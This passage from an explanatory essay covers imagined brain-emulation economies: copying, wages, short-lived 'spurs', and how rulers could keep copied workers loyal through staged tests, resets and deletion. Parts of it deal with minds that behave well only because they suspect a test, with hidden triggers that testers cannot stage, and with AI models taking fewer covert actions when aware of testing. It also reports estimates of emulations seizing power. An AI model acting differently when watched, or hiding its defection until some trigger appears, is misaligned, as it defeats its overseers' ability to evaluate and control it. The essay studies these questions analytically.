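# Short-lived copies, saved minds and loyalty in imagined economies of brain emulations

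## Brain emulations and the economy they might create

A brain emulation would be software that reproduces the signalling of one particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. Nobody has built one. Since the 1990s a few writers have tried to work out what would follow if somebody did, because an emulated worker would differ from every worker so far. She would be a computer file, and whoever held the file could copy, speed up, slow down, store or stop her.

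Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, wrote the earliest of the main texts, *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He tried to show that cheap copying would cause a population explosion among "uploads", his earlier word for emulations, and would make the evolution of human values a strong force again. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Hanson applied standard results from physics, economics and the social sciences to a world of cheap emulations ("ems"), partly to show that one can forecast the social effects of a new technology in detail. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head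 of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote essays in 2021 on "digital people" to show how strange and how stable a civilisation of such minds could become. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued that AI with human-level abilities in all areas would make it feasible to hold a society's values or institutions fixed for millions of years.

### A person as a file

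In 1994 Hanson described a way to emulate a brain in two steps. Researchers first learn how the state of each small unit of a brain (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells) changes with the signals that reach it. They then take a real brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and build a model of the whole. If the models of the units are good enough, the model of the whole should respond to the same inputs with the same sort of outputs, though it need not match the original in every detail. No one has to understand how the brain produces a thought. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows the language it is written in. He expected failures along the way, such as a model that would probably go mad because it got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong.

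Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the same behaviour through the same internal causes. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation, and their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up an answer. A good simulation might be enough for an employer who wants contracts drafted, but not for a general who wants to know how a guard would behave in a mutiny, because the general needs a copy that does what the original would do in situations nobody has tried.

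The economic argument does not depend on whether an emulation would feel anything. Shulman sets mental states aside and asks only whether emulations could replace human workers.

Copying an emulation requires only blank hardware. The copy starts with exactly the same memories and habits as the original, and the two diverge as they have different experiences. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. Such a copy, called a checkpoint, records a mind's complete state at one moment, and an operator can run the mind again from it. Resetting an emulation means replacing it with a fresh run of an earlier checkpoint, so that it loses everything since then. Ending a copy means stopping it permanently without saving its latest state.

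A brain does its work in parallel, so paying for more processors makes an emulation run faster. Hanson assumes that cost rises in proportion to speed, from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times it. Calendar time therefore differs from subjective time, which is time as the emulation experiences it. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar day holds about 1,000 subjective days, or nearly three years. The physical world seems correspondingly slow to the emulation. Hanson estimates that two emulations at that speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres of each other.

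Despite all this flexibility, Hanson assumes that people can copy emulations but can hardly redesign them. Brains remain poorly understood in his scenario, so engineers have only a limited set of useful tweaks. Much of the later argument about loyalty depends on this assumption. If engineers could write motives into a mind, a ruler would not need to search for loyal people and test them. If they can only copy minds, the ruler has to take motives as they occur in an actual person, along with everything else that person brings. Shulman loosens the assumption a little. He imagines experimenters who don't understand the mind but work by trial and error, altering the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Most of the resulting emulations are impaired or mentally ill, and the experimenters delete those and keep the rare improvement.

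Emulations must also arrive before other software can do all their jobs. Hanson gave his reasons for expecting this on The Jim Rutt Show. He had asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human ability their own subfields had covered in 20 years, and the median answer of 5 to 10 per cent implies two to four centuries for the whole distance. Jim Rutt, the host, thought ordinary AI would get there first and leave emulations little to do, because human brains have a tiny working memory and because investors prefer a technology that pays along the way to one that works completely or not at all. Hanson replied that emulations need only be the best choice for a substantial fraction of tasks. AI has since moved far faster than his survey implied, which seems to weaken the scenario more as a forecast than as a way of thinking about workers who can be copied.

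### Why wages would fall towards the cost of hardware

Hanson's 1994 article contains the wage argument in its simplest form. In his example, an emulated contract lawyer does not mind whether more people like her exist, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, while the copy would start from scratch. If a contract lawyer's wage covers the copy's hardware and whatever else the copy needs to find life worth living, the original has no reason to refuse. The copy could even begin in debt and pay for its hardware out of its earnings.

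The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Copying pays as long as the wage, *w*, is greater than *c* + *m*, where *c* is the cost of running the hardware and *m* is the smallest surplus at which a given worker will agree to another copy. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers *w*, until *w* equals *c* + *m* and copying stops.

Suppose hardware rents for 10 an hour and lawyers earn 100. A lawyer who wants only 5 above her rent will keep copying herself until the wage falls to 15. Colleagues who insist on 50 above theirs will leave the trade when the wage falls below 60. A few willing workers thus set the wage for everyone, and there are more contract lawyers than before, many of them copies of one woman.

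Two further mechanisms push copies closer to subsistence. Shulman points out that all these copies compete for computers, so the price of hardware rises to meet the falling wage. The surplus *m* would also shrink, because investors would look for capable people with modest demands, who are the most likely to repay a loan, and their copies would soon outnumber everyone else's. Hanson concedes that few people today would work at subsistence level, but his argument requires only that some would.

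The predicted fall in wages also depends on competition between emulations. A family of copies with a unique skill could behave like a software company, limiting the number of copies and selling its labour well above cost to recover what it spent on training. Hanson recognised this in 1994, and Shulman thinks that a superorganism could keep to such a limit without help from the courts. In his book, Hanson therefore says that wages fall as far as he predicts once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks are available. Governments could also block the process if they coordinated worldwide and monitored closely enough to catch illicit copying. Shulman doubts that separate national bans would last, because a country that allowed copying might soon outgrow its neighbours, which would then have to allow it too or submit to that country.

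In this story, wages are low but output is enormous. Humans lose their jobs, but those who own shares, land or other capital get richer, while those who had only their labour to sell depend on tax-funded support or charity. The emulations are poor in that they have little left after paying for the hardware that keeps them running, but they need never be hungry, ill or in physical pain.

### Hanson's figures

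The numbers that later writers repeat come from one scenario, for which Hanson chose the values he thought most likely or easiest to analyse. Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson says he does not recommend the world he describes.

Hanson assumes that almost all wages settle within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities. The typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed. The economy doubles every few weeks in the book, or about once a month in the interview with Rutt, compared with about every 15 years today. He estimates this rate from how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods and from how growth accelerated across earlier eras.

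The typical speed of emulations would depend on how fast the economy grows. If the economy doubles every month, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences about 80 years per doubling. That is close to the century or so of useful work that Hanson expects from a mind before it becomes too inflexible to compete. Much slower workers would see their jobs change in mid-career. By the same reasoning, if the economy doubled only once a year, the typical speed would be nearer 100 times human speed. Loyalties may be hard to keep for the whole era, which he guesses would last a year or two by the calendar but one or two thousand years in a typical emulation's experience.

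A clan is all the copies descended from one original human, and in the book most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each of which goes by a single name, like "John". (Hanson spoke to Klein of the best few hundred humans, so the figure is loose.) Wages are concentrated in this way because an employer who can hire any number of copies of the best lawyer has little use for the tenth best. Hanson expects members to trust their clan more than people now trust their families or an identical twin, and he has clans borrow money, bear liability and bargain over wages as units. Most of the work is done by what he calls spurs, copies that someone makes for one short task and then ends or retires. A vast population might consist mainly of copies of a thousand people, so anyone trying to govern it could learn a good deal about every John by getting to know one well.

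### The ruler's problem

Rulers depend on soldiers, tax collectors, clerks and police officers to carry out their orders. These people have aims of their own, and any of them may shirk, steal, leak, refuse to fire on a crowd or join a coup. Rulers try to keep them loyal by paying them well, indoctrinating them, spying on them and setting them against each other, but the people who do the paying, indoctrinating and spying may be disloyal too. Loyalty can also fade over time, so an officer who was devoted at thirty may be disillusioned at fifty.

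Emulation seems to remove this problem, as Shulman explains. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties. Before relying on one, the ruler's staff can give its copies exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations and observe the software directly while it runs. If it passes, they can copy it billions of times to fill an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. A fresh copy replaces each one after a short spell of work, before experience can alter its motives. There might be one such official for each of the other residents. Shulman thinks a government could use this system to ban weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution, and also to build "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Hanson, who is less interested in tyranny, also expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations, partly because a leader could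 run faster than the subjects and put short-lived copies in positions of trust.

Loyalty here means a settled disposition to serve a given person, group or goal even when defecting would be advantageous. Rulers have always had to keep earning loyalty, but in Shulman's picture they can preserve it by resetting copies to a saved loyal state. For this to work, the original must be loyal, and the tests must catch anyone who only pretends to be. Each copy must be reset before its loyalty changes, yet late enough for it to have learned something useful. Whoever operates the resets must also be reliable. In Shulman's scheme the members also consent to their own deletion, so it starts with minds that are already willing.

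### How far brain emulation has come

The most complete brain maps so far are of small animals. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* a full wiring map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest yet by number of neurons. They add that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a map of a female fly's brain into a running model. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it was 91 per cent accurate on 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, and it leaves out most of the brain's chemical signalling. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems showed a fly brain model driving a virtual body that walked, groomed and ate. According to The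 Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the brain model came from the 2024 work, Eon had not released the new link to the body, and the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

That would be a large jump. The largest densely mapped pieces of mouse and human brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list are each about one cubic millimetre, which is 0.00007 per cent of a human brain. No team has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Max Schons, a co-author of that survey, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a complete mouse map is now possible in about five years for $100 million, and he expects a human brain on a computer within the next few decades. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar guess. Both estimates come from people close to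 the work. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian critique of the Eon demonstration, points out that a wiring map lacks the strength of each connection and the way it changes with learning. An emulated worker would need both, even just to remember what she learned earlier the same day.

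## Copying workers from a tested template

A template is the saved, trained and tested state of an emulation from which somebody makes working copies. Each copy starts with the template's skill, temperament and loyalty. Skill is what she can do, such as drafting a contract or spotting a forged permit. Temperament is how she tends to react, for instance whether she is patient, brave or easily bored. Loyalty is what keeps her serving a ruler, a clan or a cause under temptation. An employer who can copy minds but hardly redesign them cannot combine one woman's skill with another's loyalty, so he has to find a person with enough of both. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and suitable views on personal identity. (Somebody who thinks she survives as long as a copy of her does will object less to deletion.)

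An employer can judge skill from a day's output and temperament from a few weeks of ordinary work. Loyalty is harder to judge because it affects behavior only when a worker could gain by defecting, and such chances are rare in a well-run office. An employer who wants a loyal template therefore has to create them on purpose.

### Why training and testing cost so little per worker

Hanson points out that training costs less per worker when an employer trains one emulation and then copies it many times. If training costs *T*, testing costs *S* and there are *n* copies, each copy's share of the cost is (*T* + *S*)/*n*.

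Suppose again that hardware rents for 10 an hour. Running one emulation around the clock for 20 subjective years of training costs about 1.75 million, not counting the cost of her teachers. Spread over a million copies, that comes to 1.75 each, or about ten minutes' rent. A programme of 3,000 loyalty tests lasting ten hours each adds 300,000, or 0.30 per copy. If the employer trained 1,000 candidates, kept one and deleted the rest, training would cost only a little over a week's rent per working copy.

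Hanson therefore expects employers to want results that vary widely among trainees but very little among workers. An employer who can copy workers would benefit from a teaching method that ruins 999 students and turns one into a genius. In Shulman's version, testers teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, compare the results, build the next template from the best performers and delete the others. Some of the methods would work only on that one mind, while others would also work on unrelated emulations. He thinks experimenters could use the same procedure to strengthen a template's willingness to sacrifice herself, in which case they could partly train loyalty instead of only searching for it.

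Experimenters who select for output may also get traits they did not look for. Shulman warns that competition could force emulations to adopt changes that raise productivity but add some risk of insanity or altered values. Loyalty test results therefore apply only to the saved state that was tested, and an employer who trains the emulation further has to test it again.

Hanson expects most working emulations to be near the peak of their productivity, at a subjective age of 50 or more. This should help a little, since he expects older emulations to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more agreeable and conscientious. But a woman of 50 also has a family, political opinions and perhaps a religion. Hanson expects the first scans, which would destroy the brain, to be of people at the height of their careers, so the earliest templates would come with adult loyalties that no employer had chosen.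 Later scans would be of younger people, who learn more easily.

### Testing loyalty on copies

Shulman proposes using psychological tests, staged situations and software observation to secure "trusted motivations". Testers run all three on copies, but the methods differ in how much they can reveal.

Questionnaires and interviews alone are weak evidence of loyalty, because anyone who wants the job can work out the right answers. They become somewhat stronger evidence when an interviewer can question a hundred copies of a candidate separately and under different pretexts, so that one copy thinks she is applying for promotion and another thinks she is talking to an old friend. A candidate who is only pretending to be loyal has to keep up the pretence in every conversation.

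In a staged situation, testers might offer a copy a bribe, tell her that rebels have deposed the ruler, or order her to fire on a crowd. The template never learns about the test, so the next copy made from it remembers none of the earlier trials. This lets the testers change one detail at a time, such as doubling the bribe or having the copy's sister offer it instead of a stranger, to find out when the copies give in. No human security service can test its own staff this way, because an officer who has seen through one trap will expect the next.

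How much testers can learn from observing the software depends on how well they understand brains, and in Hanson's scenario they understand them poorly. They could record every signal in a copy's brain and still be unable to tell a treasonable thought from a daydream. They could instead record many copies lying on instruction, look for patterns that go with lying, and then watch for those patterns in other copies. Hanson suggests another method, in which one emulation reads the surface of another's mind by putting matching brain areas into matching states. This should work best between close copies, so the best mind-reader for a suspect might be another copy of the same person, whose loyalty is equally in question.

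Both techniques are better at detecting feigned loyalty than at predicting whether sincere loyalty will last. A guard may be sincere today and still join the rebels if she learns that the ruler murdered his predecessor. Testers who watch her thoughts before she learns this will see that she is loyal, because she has nothing to hide yet.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose similar checks for advanced AI. They think a designed system could eventually be more dependable than a person, because it might pursue its intended goal single-mindedly, whereas most people will always have other desires, such as survival, status or sex. A template made from a person keeps those desires, so loyalty tests on her are partly a way to find out what would make one of them outweigh her devotion.

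### Loyalty or caution

Hanson expects emulations to consent to sometimes being put into simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time. An emulation in an unusual situation, such as being alone with the keys to the treasury, would suspect that she is in one. Hanson thinks this suspicion would make emulations "especially loyal and reliable" in such situations.

Suppose a purely self-interested emulation believes with probability *q* that an opportunity to defect is real. If she defects, she gains *G* if it is real and loses *L* if it is a test, so she defects only if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*. If she thinks that one such opportunity in ten is real, *G* must be more than nine times *L*. A ruler can lower *q* by staging many false opportunities for every real one, which should be easy because most emulations already live and work in virtual reality.

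A treasurer who leaves the money alone because the opportunity might be a test is cautious rather than loyal. A loyal treasurer would leave it alone even if she were certain that nobody was testing her. The two behave the same while the doubt lasts, and a ruler who only wants his treasury safe may not mind which kind he has. Their behavior differs once the cautious one is sure the opportunity is real, or when she has little to lose. A copy due to end within the hour has hardly any future for the ruler to threaten, so he would have to threaten something else she cares about, such as her clan's reputation or the future use of her template.

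Suspicion also makes test results harder to interpret. If copies behave well because they suspect a test, their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do otherwise. The results still apply to the job if copies are equally suspicious at work, but the ruler then has to keep them that suspicious for as long as he employs them. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that AI models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested.

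Some writers on AI think simulation would not deter a capable mind at all. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smart AI would work out with great confidence that it had left the synthetic environment, because the real world would be the first place it had been that could explain everything it had ever seen. That argument is about a superintelligence. It applies less well to an emulation, who has human-level intelligence and whose ordinary surroundings are virtual whether or not anyone is testing her. If a copy notices a flaw in the simulation, the testers can ask her what it was, fix it and try again with a fresh copy.

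### What a clean record can prove

Suppose testers put copies through 3,000 varied situations in which defecting would pay, and no copy defects. If the true rate of defection in such situations is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. (A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean tests.)

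That record would be excellent for one bodyguard but much less reassuring for an army, because a million copies who each met such a situation once could still produce up to 1,000 defections. Lowering that limit to one would take about three million clean tests. At ten hours each, the tests would use 30 hours of running time per working copy, which an employer could easily provide. Thinking of three million situations that really differ from each other would be far harder.

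A tester learns nothing new by repeating an identical test on an identical copy. An emulation is software, so the same saved state with the same inputs will produce the same behaviour, apart from any randomness that programmers build in. Seeing 1,000 identical copies refuse a bribe under identical conditions is therefore no more informative than seeing one refuse it, unlike seeing 1,000 human recruits refuse. Defections would also tend to come in clumps, because copies who meet the same temptation in the same state will all give in.

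The calculation also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of what the copies will face at work. Testers will naturally stage the ploys they have heard of, such as bribes, blackmail, forged orders and appeals from relatives. If real conspirators use a different ploy, the 0.1 per cent limit does not apply.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman want developers to test AI systems in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones designed to bring out bad behaviour. But testers cannot cover a situation that they cannot produce and the subject would recognise. Suppose a guard secretly decides to stay loyal until somebody shows her the two prime factors of an enormous number. She can check the answer by multiplying, but a tester who does not know the factors cannot stage the scene. This example is contrived, but there are more realistic cases in history. Nobody can convincingly stage a war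 fought with weapons that do not exist yet, or the discovery that would destroy a state religion, but a guard would recognise either when it happened.

*AGI and Lock-in* contains a partial answer. An institution can test its systems most heavily on the most common situations, and a sufficiently conservative one can keep them away from any input that makes their behaviour doubtful, even if this leads to worse decisions. For routine work, it could also keep resetting them to the tested state. This might work well for a clerk who stamps permits, but it is less useful for a palace guard, whom the ruler employs largely to deal with unforeseen events.

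### Would employers copy the most docile people?

A ruler could worry less about these gaps if the people the templates were made from were already docile. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks they would be. Hanson says employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity, and Caplan asks why they would not pick the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life".

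Caplan (2016) sets out the reasoning in five steps:

1. Most people would not regard emulations as human, and neither would the law.
2. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in, and without moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests.
3. The only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that an owner does not know how much they can do, and this matters even less if he can select docile people in advance.
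4. Copying gives him that knowledge. He runs a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, sees what they achieve and punishes any other copy who falls short.
5. As the economy grows, treating emulations well becomes more expensive, and since they are "bred for docility" there is little reason to fear an organised rebellion.

Docility also saves money, because the owner of a docile worker doesn't have to spend anything on frightening her. Caplan sees whole brain emulation as a quicker route to the model slaves that science fiction writers imagine creating through genetic engineering. He doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he does not consider this a tragedy.

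Peter McCluskey, in a comment on Caplan's post, doubted that employers would know so much. Early trials predict later performance only if the work stays much the same for long stretches of the worker's own time. If a human owner checked on ordinary emulations once a day, three or four years would pass for them between checks, and McCluskey compared the emulations to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner could appoint emulations as supervisors, but McCluskey expected them to sympathise with the emulations under them, as human managers do with their staff. Selection for docility would then have to work on the managers too, even though they need more initiative than anyone else.

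Hanson's reply is mostly about productivity. In *My Caplan Turing Test* he writes that "Docility doesn't seem to describe our most productive workers today well". He thinks docility is a poor fit for work that requires creativity, careful thought, initiative or persuasion. He adds that docility could be worth so much to employers only if emulations' rebellions were frequent and very costly. Slave owners would then suffer from either frequent rebellions or extremely docile workers, and free workers would have the advantage in both cases.

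Hanson had already made a related point in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who expected employers to drug and alter emulations until they thought only about the task in hand. Hanson answers that breaks make people more productive, that a wandering mind finds problems nobody has assigned to it, and that workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who build alliances. These habits are also useful to conspirators, because a worker who looks for hidden problems may find one in the regime, and someone who is good at building alliances can organise a mutiny.

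In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson allows that emulations may be somewhat more submissive and more devoted to work than people are today. He notes that behaviour at work has varied a great deal in the past, and that men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He rejects only Caplan's extreme version. *Caplan Audits Age of Em* describes Caplan's emulations as never disagreeing with each other, forming groups only on command and having no personality in the human sense. Hanson had read dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and found none that favoured such people, and he asked Caplan to name some. Caplan had earlier objected that studies of motivation mostly concern workers who are free to quit, and offered Stalin's nuclear scientists as people who did brilliant work in fear of execution. They are a better example of what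 threats can achieve than of docility, since nothing in Caplan's account suggests that Stalin picked them for being meek.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also raises an objection about the first templates. The first scans would kill the person scanned, so he argues that either the volunteers regard emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them against their will. In neither case would an employer who treated emulations as Caplan describes start with a contented servant. The employer would have to find volunteers who knew how their copies would be treated and did not object.

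The two economists draw opposite conclusions about danger. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan holds that humans will stay in charge as long as emulations are robot-like, but that human-like emulations would probably do terrible things to the first generation of humans they met. He uses much the same arithmetic as in the case of the million copies. If each generation of emulations has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and about 100 generations pass in a calendar year, the chance over the year is about 40 per cent. Hanson does not guarantee that this won't happen. After a debate in October 2016, Caplan reported that Hanson put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year at 30 per cent, and Hanson commented that he had meant to say "at most".

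Even if Caplan is right about whom employers would copy, docility is a poor substitute for loyalty. A docile guard does what she is told, so a usurper who gains control of the chain of command can have her arrest the ruler, an order a loyal guard would refuse. A ruler who relies on docile copies is therefore safe from his guards' own ambitions but has to protect the chain of command.

Hanson's objection also applies less to rulers than to firms. A firm that turns away able but independent people loses business to one that hires them, while a ruler without close rivals can tolerate less able guards. Docility can be worth some loss of ability even if he expects rebellions to be rare, because he would lose everything in a single successful coup. But he also needs detectives who can uncover a plot and commanders who can act when communications fail. For these posts he has to copy people who think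 for themselves, who are probably also the most likely to recognise a loyalty test.

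## Copies made for a single task

An employer with a trusted template still has to decide how long each copy should work. In Hanson's scenario, spurs do most of the work. These are copies that work for at most one day before they end or retire. Many would work on tasks of about one subjective hour, and Hanson estimates that using them would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Spurs would be so ordinary that a virtual office would normally hide them, although anyone could ask to see them.

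Hanson's argument is about cost, so it applies equally to employers who do not care about loyalty. A ruler would want short-lived officials because their loyalty has no time to fade. In jobs that suit spurs, he would save money and gain protection against fading loyalty. In other jobs, he would have to pay extra for that protection or do without it.

### How a spur differs from other copies

A spur is an experienced worker from her first minute, and the only things she doesn't know about are those that have happened since the operator saved the template.

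A spur is a copy made for a single task, and when she ends, only the work she handed over remains. A permanent worker also starts as a copy, but she continues from day to day, sleeps, takes time off and remembers what she has learned. An operator pauses a copy by saving her latest state and then stopping her. A paused copy takes up storage but no processing, and when the operator restarts her, she has missed only the time in between. A retired copy keeps running without a job, usually very slowly.

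Hanson calls slow retirement very cheap. It is cheap per calendar day, but an hour of experience costs the same at any speed, because he assumes that cost rises in proportion to speed. A spur who works for one hour and then retires doubles her total cost once she has experienced an hour of retirement, however slowly she runs. An employer under pressure to cut costs would therefore prefer to end his spurs rather than retire them, if they or their clan allow it.

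### When a spur is cheaper than a permanent worker

Spurs, the copies made for a single task, save money mainly because nobody has to pay for their sleep and leisure. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day, so a permanent worker would have to run for 24 hours to do 12 hours of work. Pausing her overnight would not help, because an emulated brain still needs sleep.

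Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* gives the example of an emulated surgeon who performs five operations a day and has nothing to remember from one day to the next. The hospital lets her sleep for one night and saves her in the morning. When a copy gets tired, the hospital deletes her after her current operation and uses a rested copy from that same morning for the next one, so it never has to pay for a second night's sleep.

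Alexander describes a similar arrangement for holidays. One emulation is always on holiday, and every morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for a day and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays, while 99.9 per cent of the workforce is at work. He also suggests running a worker a thousand times faster during her week off, so that she is back at work almost at once. On Hanson's assumption about costs, this saves calendar time but no money.

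The catch is that a spur may need a briefing. A simple calculation, which is not Hanson's own, shows how much briefing an employer can afford. If a spur spends *b* hours on briefing and then works for *h* hours, each hour worked costs

(*h* + *b*)/*h* = 1 + *b*/*h*

hours of running. The permanent worker costs 2, so the spur is cheaper as long as her briefing takes less time than her work. A one-hour job with 15 minutes of briefing costs 1.25 against 2.

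The time a spur spends learning something counts towards *b* only if a permanent worker would already know it. Any surgeon has to read a new patient's file, so reading it is part of the work. If the patient had an operation yesterday, a spur's time reading about it counts, because the permanent surgeon would remember it. The time a spur spends writing notes for her successors also counts if a permanent worker could have kept the information in her head.

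The cost depends heavily on the length of the job. These are the hours of running that a spur needs for each hour worked:

| Working time | 5 minutes of briefing | 15 minutes of briefing | 1 hour of briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.50 | 2.50 | 7.00 |
| 1 hour | 1.08 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 12 hours | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 |

A spur who works a full day before she ends is almost always a bargain, even if she needs an hour of briefing. But a ruler who replaces his guards every 10 minutes, and needs 15 minutes to brief each one, pays more than he would for permanent guards.

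A factor of two or three could come from the same arithmetic. With no briefing, a spur costs half as much for the same work as somebody who works 12 hours every day. If the permanent worker also takes two days off a week, she works 60 hours out of 168, and the factor rises to 2.8. Hanson's estimate is therefore close to the most that an employer could save by avoiding sleep and leisure alone, and long briefings would reduce that saving.

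### Starting every job from a worker's best moment

Shulman had proposed a more ambitious version in 2010. The operator saves an emulation's state regularly and finds the saved state in which she was most productive, perhaps from a morning when she had slept well and nobody had interrupted her. Whenever a short job comes in, he starts a copy from that state, lets her do the job and deletes her immediately afterwards. He then gives the hardware to a fresh copy for the next job.

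Some jobs take longer than the good state would last. For these, an emulation first learns what the job requires, and the operator then takes a new snapshot of her and uses it to make copies for the separate parts. For example, a lawyer might read a case file for ten hours, sleep for eight so that she is rested when the snapshot is taken, and then become 100 copies who each draft one section in an hour. The reading and sleeping add about 11 minutes of running time per copy, so each hour of drafting takes 1.18 hours in total. With only two copies, the same preparation would add nine hours to each, and a permanent lawyer would be far cheaper.

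The best state might be hard to find. If the operator saves a checkpoint every five minutes, a year of 16-hour days gives him about 70,000 waking states. The most productive hour may have been due to an easy job rather than a good starting state. He could shortlist 100 states and run a copy from each through the same 50 one-hour jobs. That would take 5,000 hours of running, which is trivial if he goes on to make a million copies. But the best state may depend on the job. A calm copy might be better at proofreading, while a negotiator might do better slightly on edge.

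### How large the gain could be

Shulman thinks this method might multiply productivity "severalfold" for tasks that take less than about an hour. Part of that gain is time saved on sleep, which Hanson also counts. The rest has to come from the gap between a worker's best state and her average one. Shulman writes that human productivity varies dramatically with fatigue, distraction and boredom. The three studies he cites for this are all about fatigue or rest, and none compares people's best hours with their average hours.

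The first is a laboratory experiment on 48 healthy adults that Van Dongen and colleagues published in 2003. They randomly assigned 35 of them to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 nights, while the others went without sleep for three nights. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the six-hour group finished with about as many lapses of attention as people who had missed one whole night, and the eight-hour group showed no reliable decline. Lapses rose almost in a straight line with the total time people had spent awake beyond about 16 hours a day. Alexander's holidaymakers, who work for 24 hours at a stretch, would therefore perform poorly by the end, and their employer would do better to replace them sooner.

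The tired participants were also largely unaware of how much their performance had declined, so an operator looking for a worker's best state should measure her output rather than ask how she feels. But the experiment mainly shows the effects of lost sleep, and a permanent worker who sleeps eight hours a night has no such deficit for a spur to avoid.

The second study, *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (Barger, Ayas and colleagues, 2006), surveyed 2,737 first-year hospital doctors in the United States and collected 17,003 monthly reports. It compared each doctor's months with and without shifts of at least 24 hours. The doctors reported at least one significant error due to fatigue in 3.8 per cent of months with no such shifts, 9.8 per cent of months with one to four, and 16 per cent of months with five or more.

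Those are large differences, but the doctors themselves judged which errors were due to fatigue. They also worked over 40 per cent more hours a week in the months with the most long shifts than in the months with none. A randomised trial cited by Barger and colleagues found a smaller effect. Doctors in that trial made 36 per cent more serious errors on a schedule with long shifts than on one with shifts under 16 hours. These results are a good reason to keep tired people out of operating theatres, but they do not suggest that a rested surgeon gets through several times as many operations.

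The third study comes closest to an ordinary office. Henning, Jacques and colleagues (1997), in *Frequent short rest breaks from computer work*, prompted computer operators at two workplaces to take three 30-second breaks and one three-minute break every hour, on top of their usual ones. The operators took about half of the added breaks. Productivity did not improve among the 73 operators at the larger site, but it did among the 19 at the smaller site when the breaks included stretching exercises. The researchers did not assign people to groups at random, so even that result is weak.

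Later research also points to small effects. *The impact of supplementary short rest breaks on task performance* (Wendsche, Lohmann-Haislah and Wegge, 2016) combined 11 studies with 705 participants. Extra short breaks raised the quantity of work by 0.12 standard deviations and its quality by 0.23, although the breaks took 9.3 per cent of working time. If the standard deviation of output is 20 per cent of the average, the gain in quantity is only about 2.4 per cent. A short break may restore a worker less fully than returning her to her best morning would, so Shulman's method could produce larger gains. But these results make it unlikely that removing ordinary daytime fatigue would raise output severalfold.

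In a passage that Alexander quotes from the book, Hanson writes that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent per minute of rest. At these rates, a worker is 6 per cent below her best after an hour and needs a six-minute break. Including the break, she takes 66 minutes to do what fresh copies could do in 60, or 10 per cent more time.

Hanson infers from these figures that employers will design many tasks to last about an hour. That seems to follow only if briefings are very short. If a replacement needs 15 minutes of briefing, the employer loses less time by giving the tired copy her six-minute break and letting her carry on until she needs to sleep. One-hour spurs make more sense for jobs that naturally take an hour.

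On these estimates, a one-hour spur with 15 minutes of briefing does roughly 1.6 times as much work per hour of running as a permanent worker on a 12-hour day. Freshness might raise that to about 1.8. For a fivefold gain, the spur would have to get about three times as much done per working hour as the permanent worker does on average. Some writers and mathematicians might say they have hours that productive, but nobody in these studies measured them, and it is unclear how often a good hour on one problem would have been a good hour on another.

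### Which jobs can be cut into short turns

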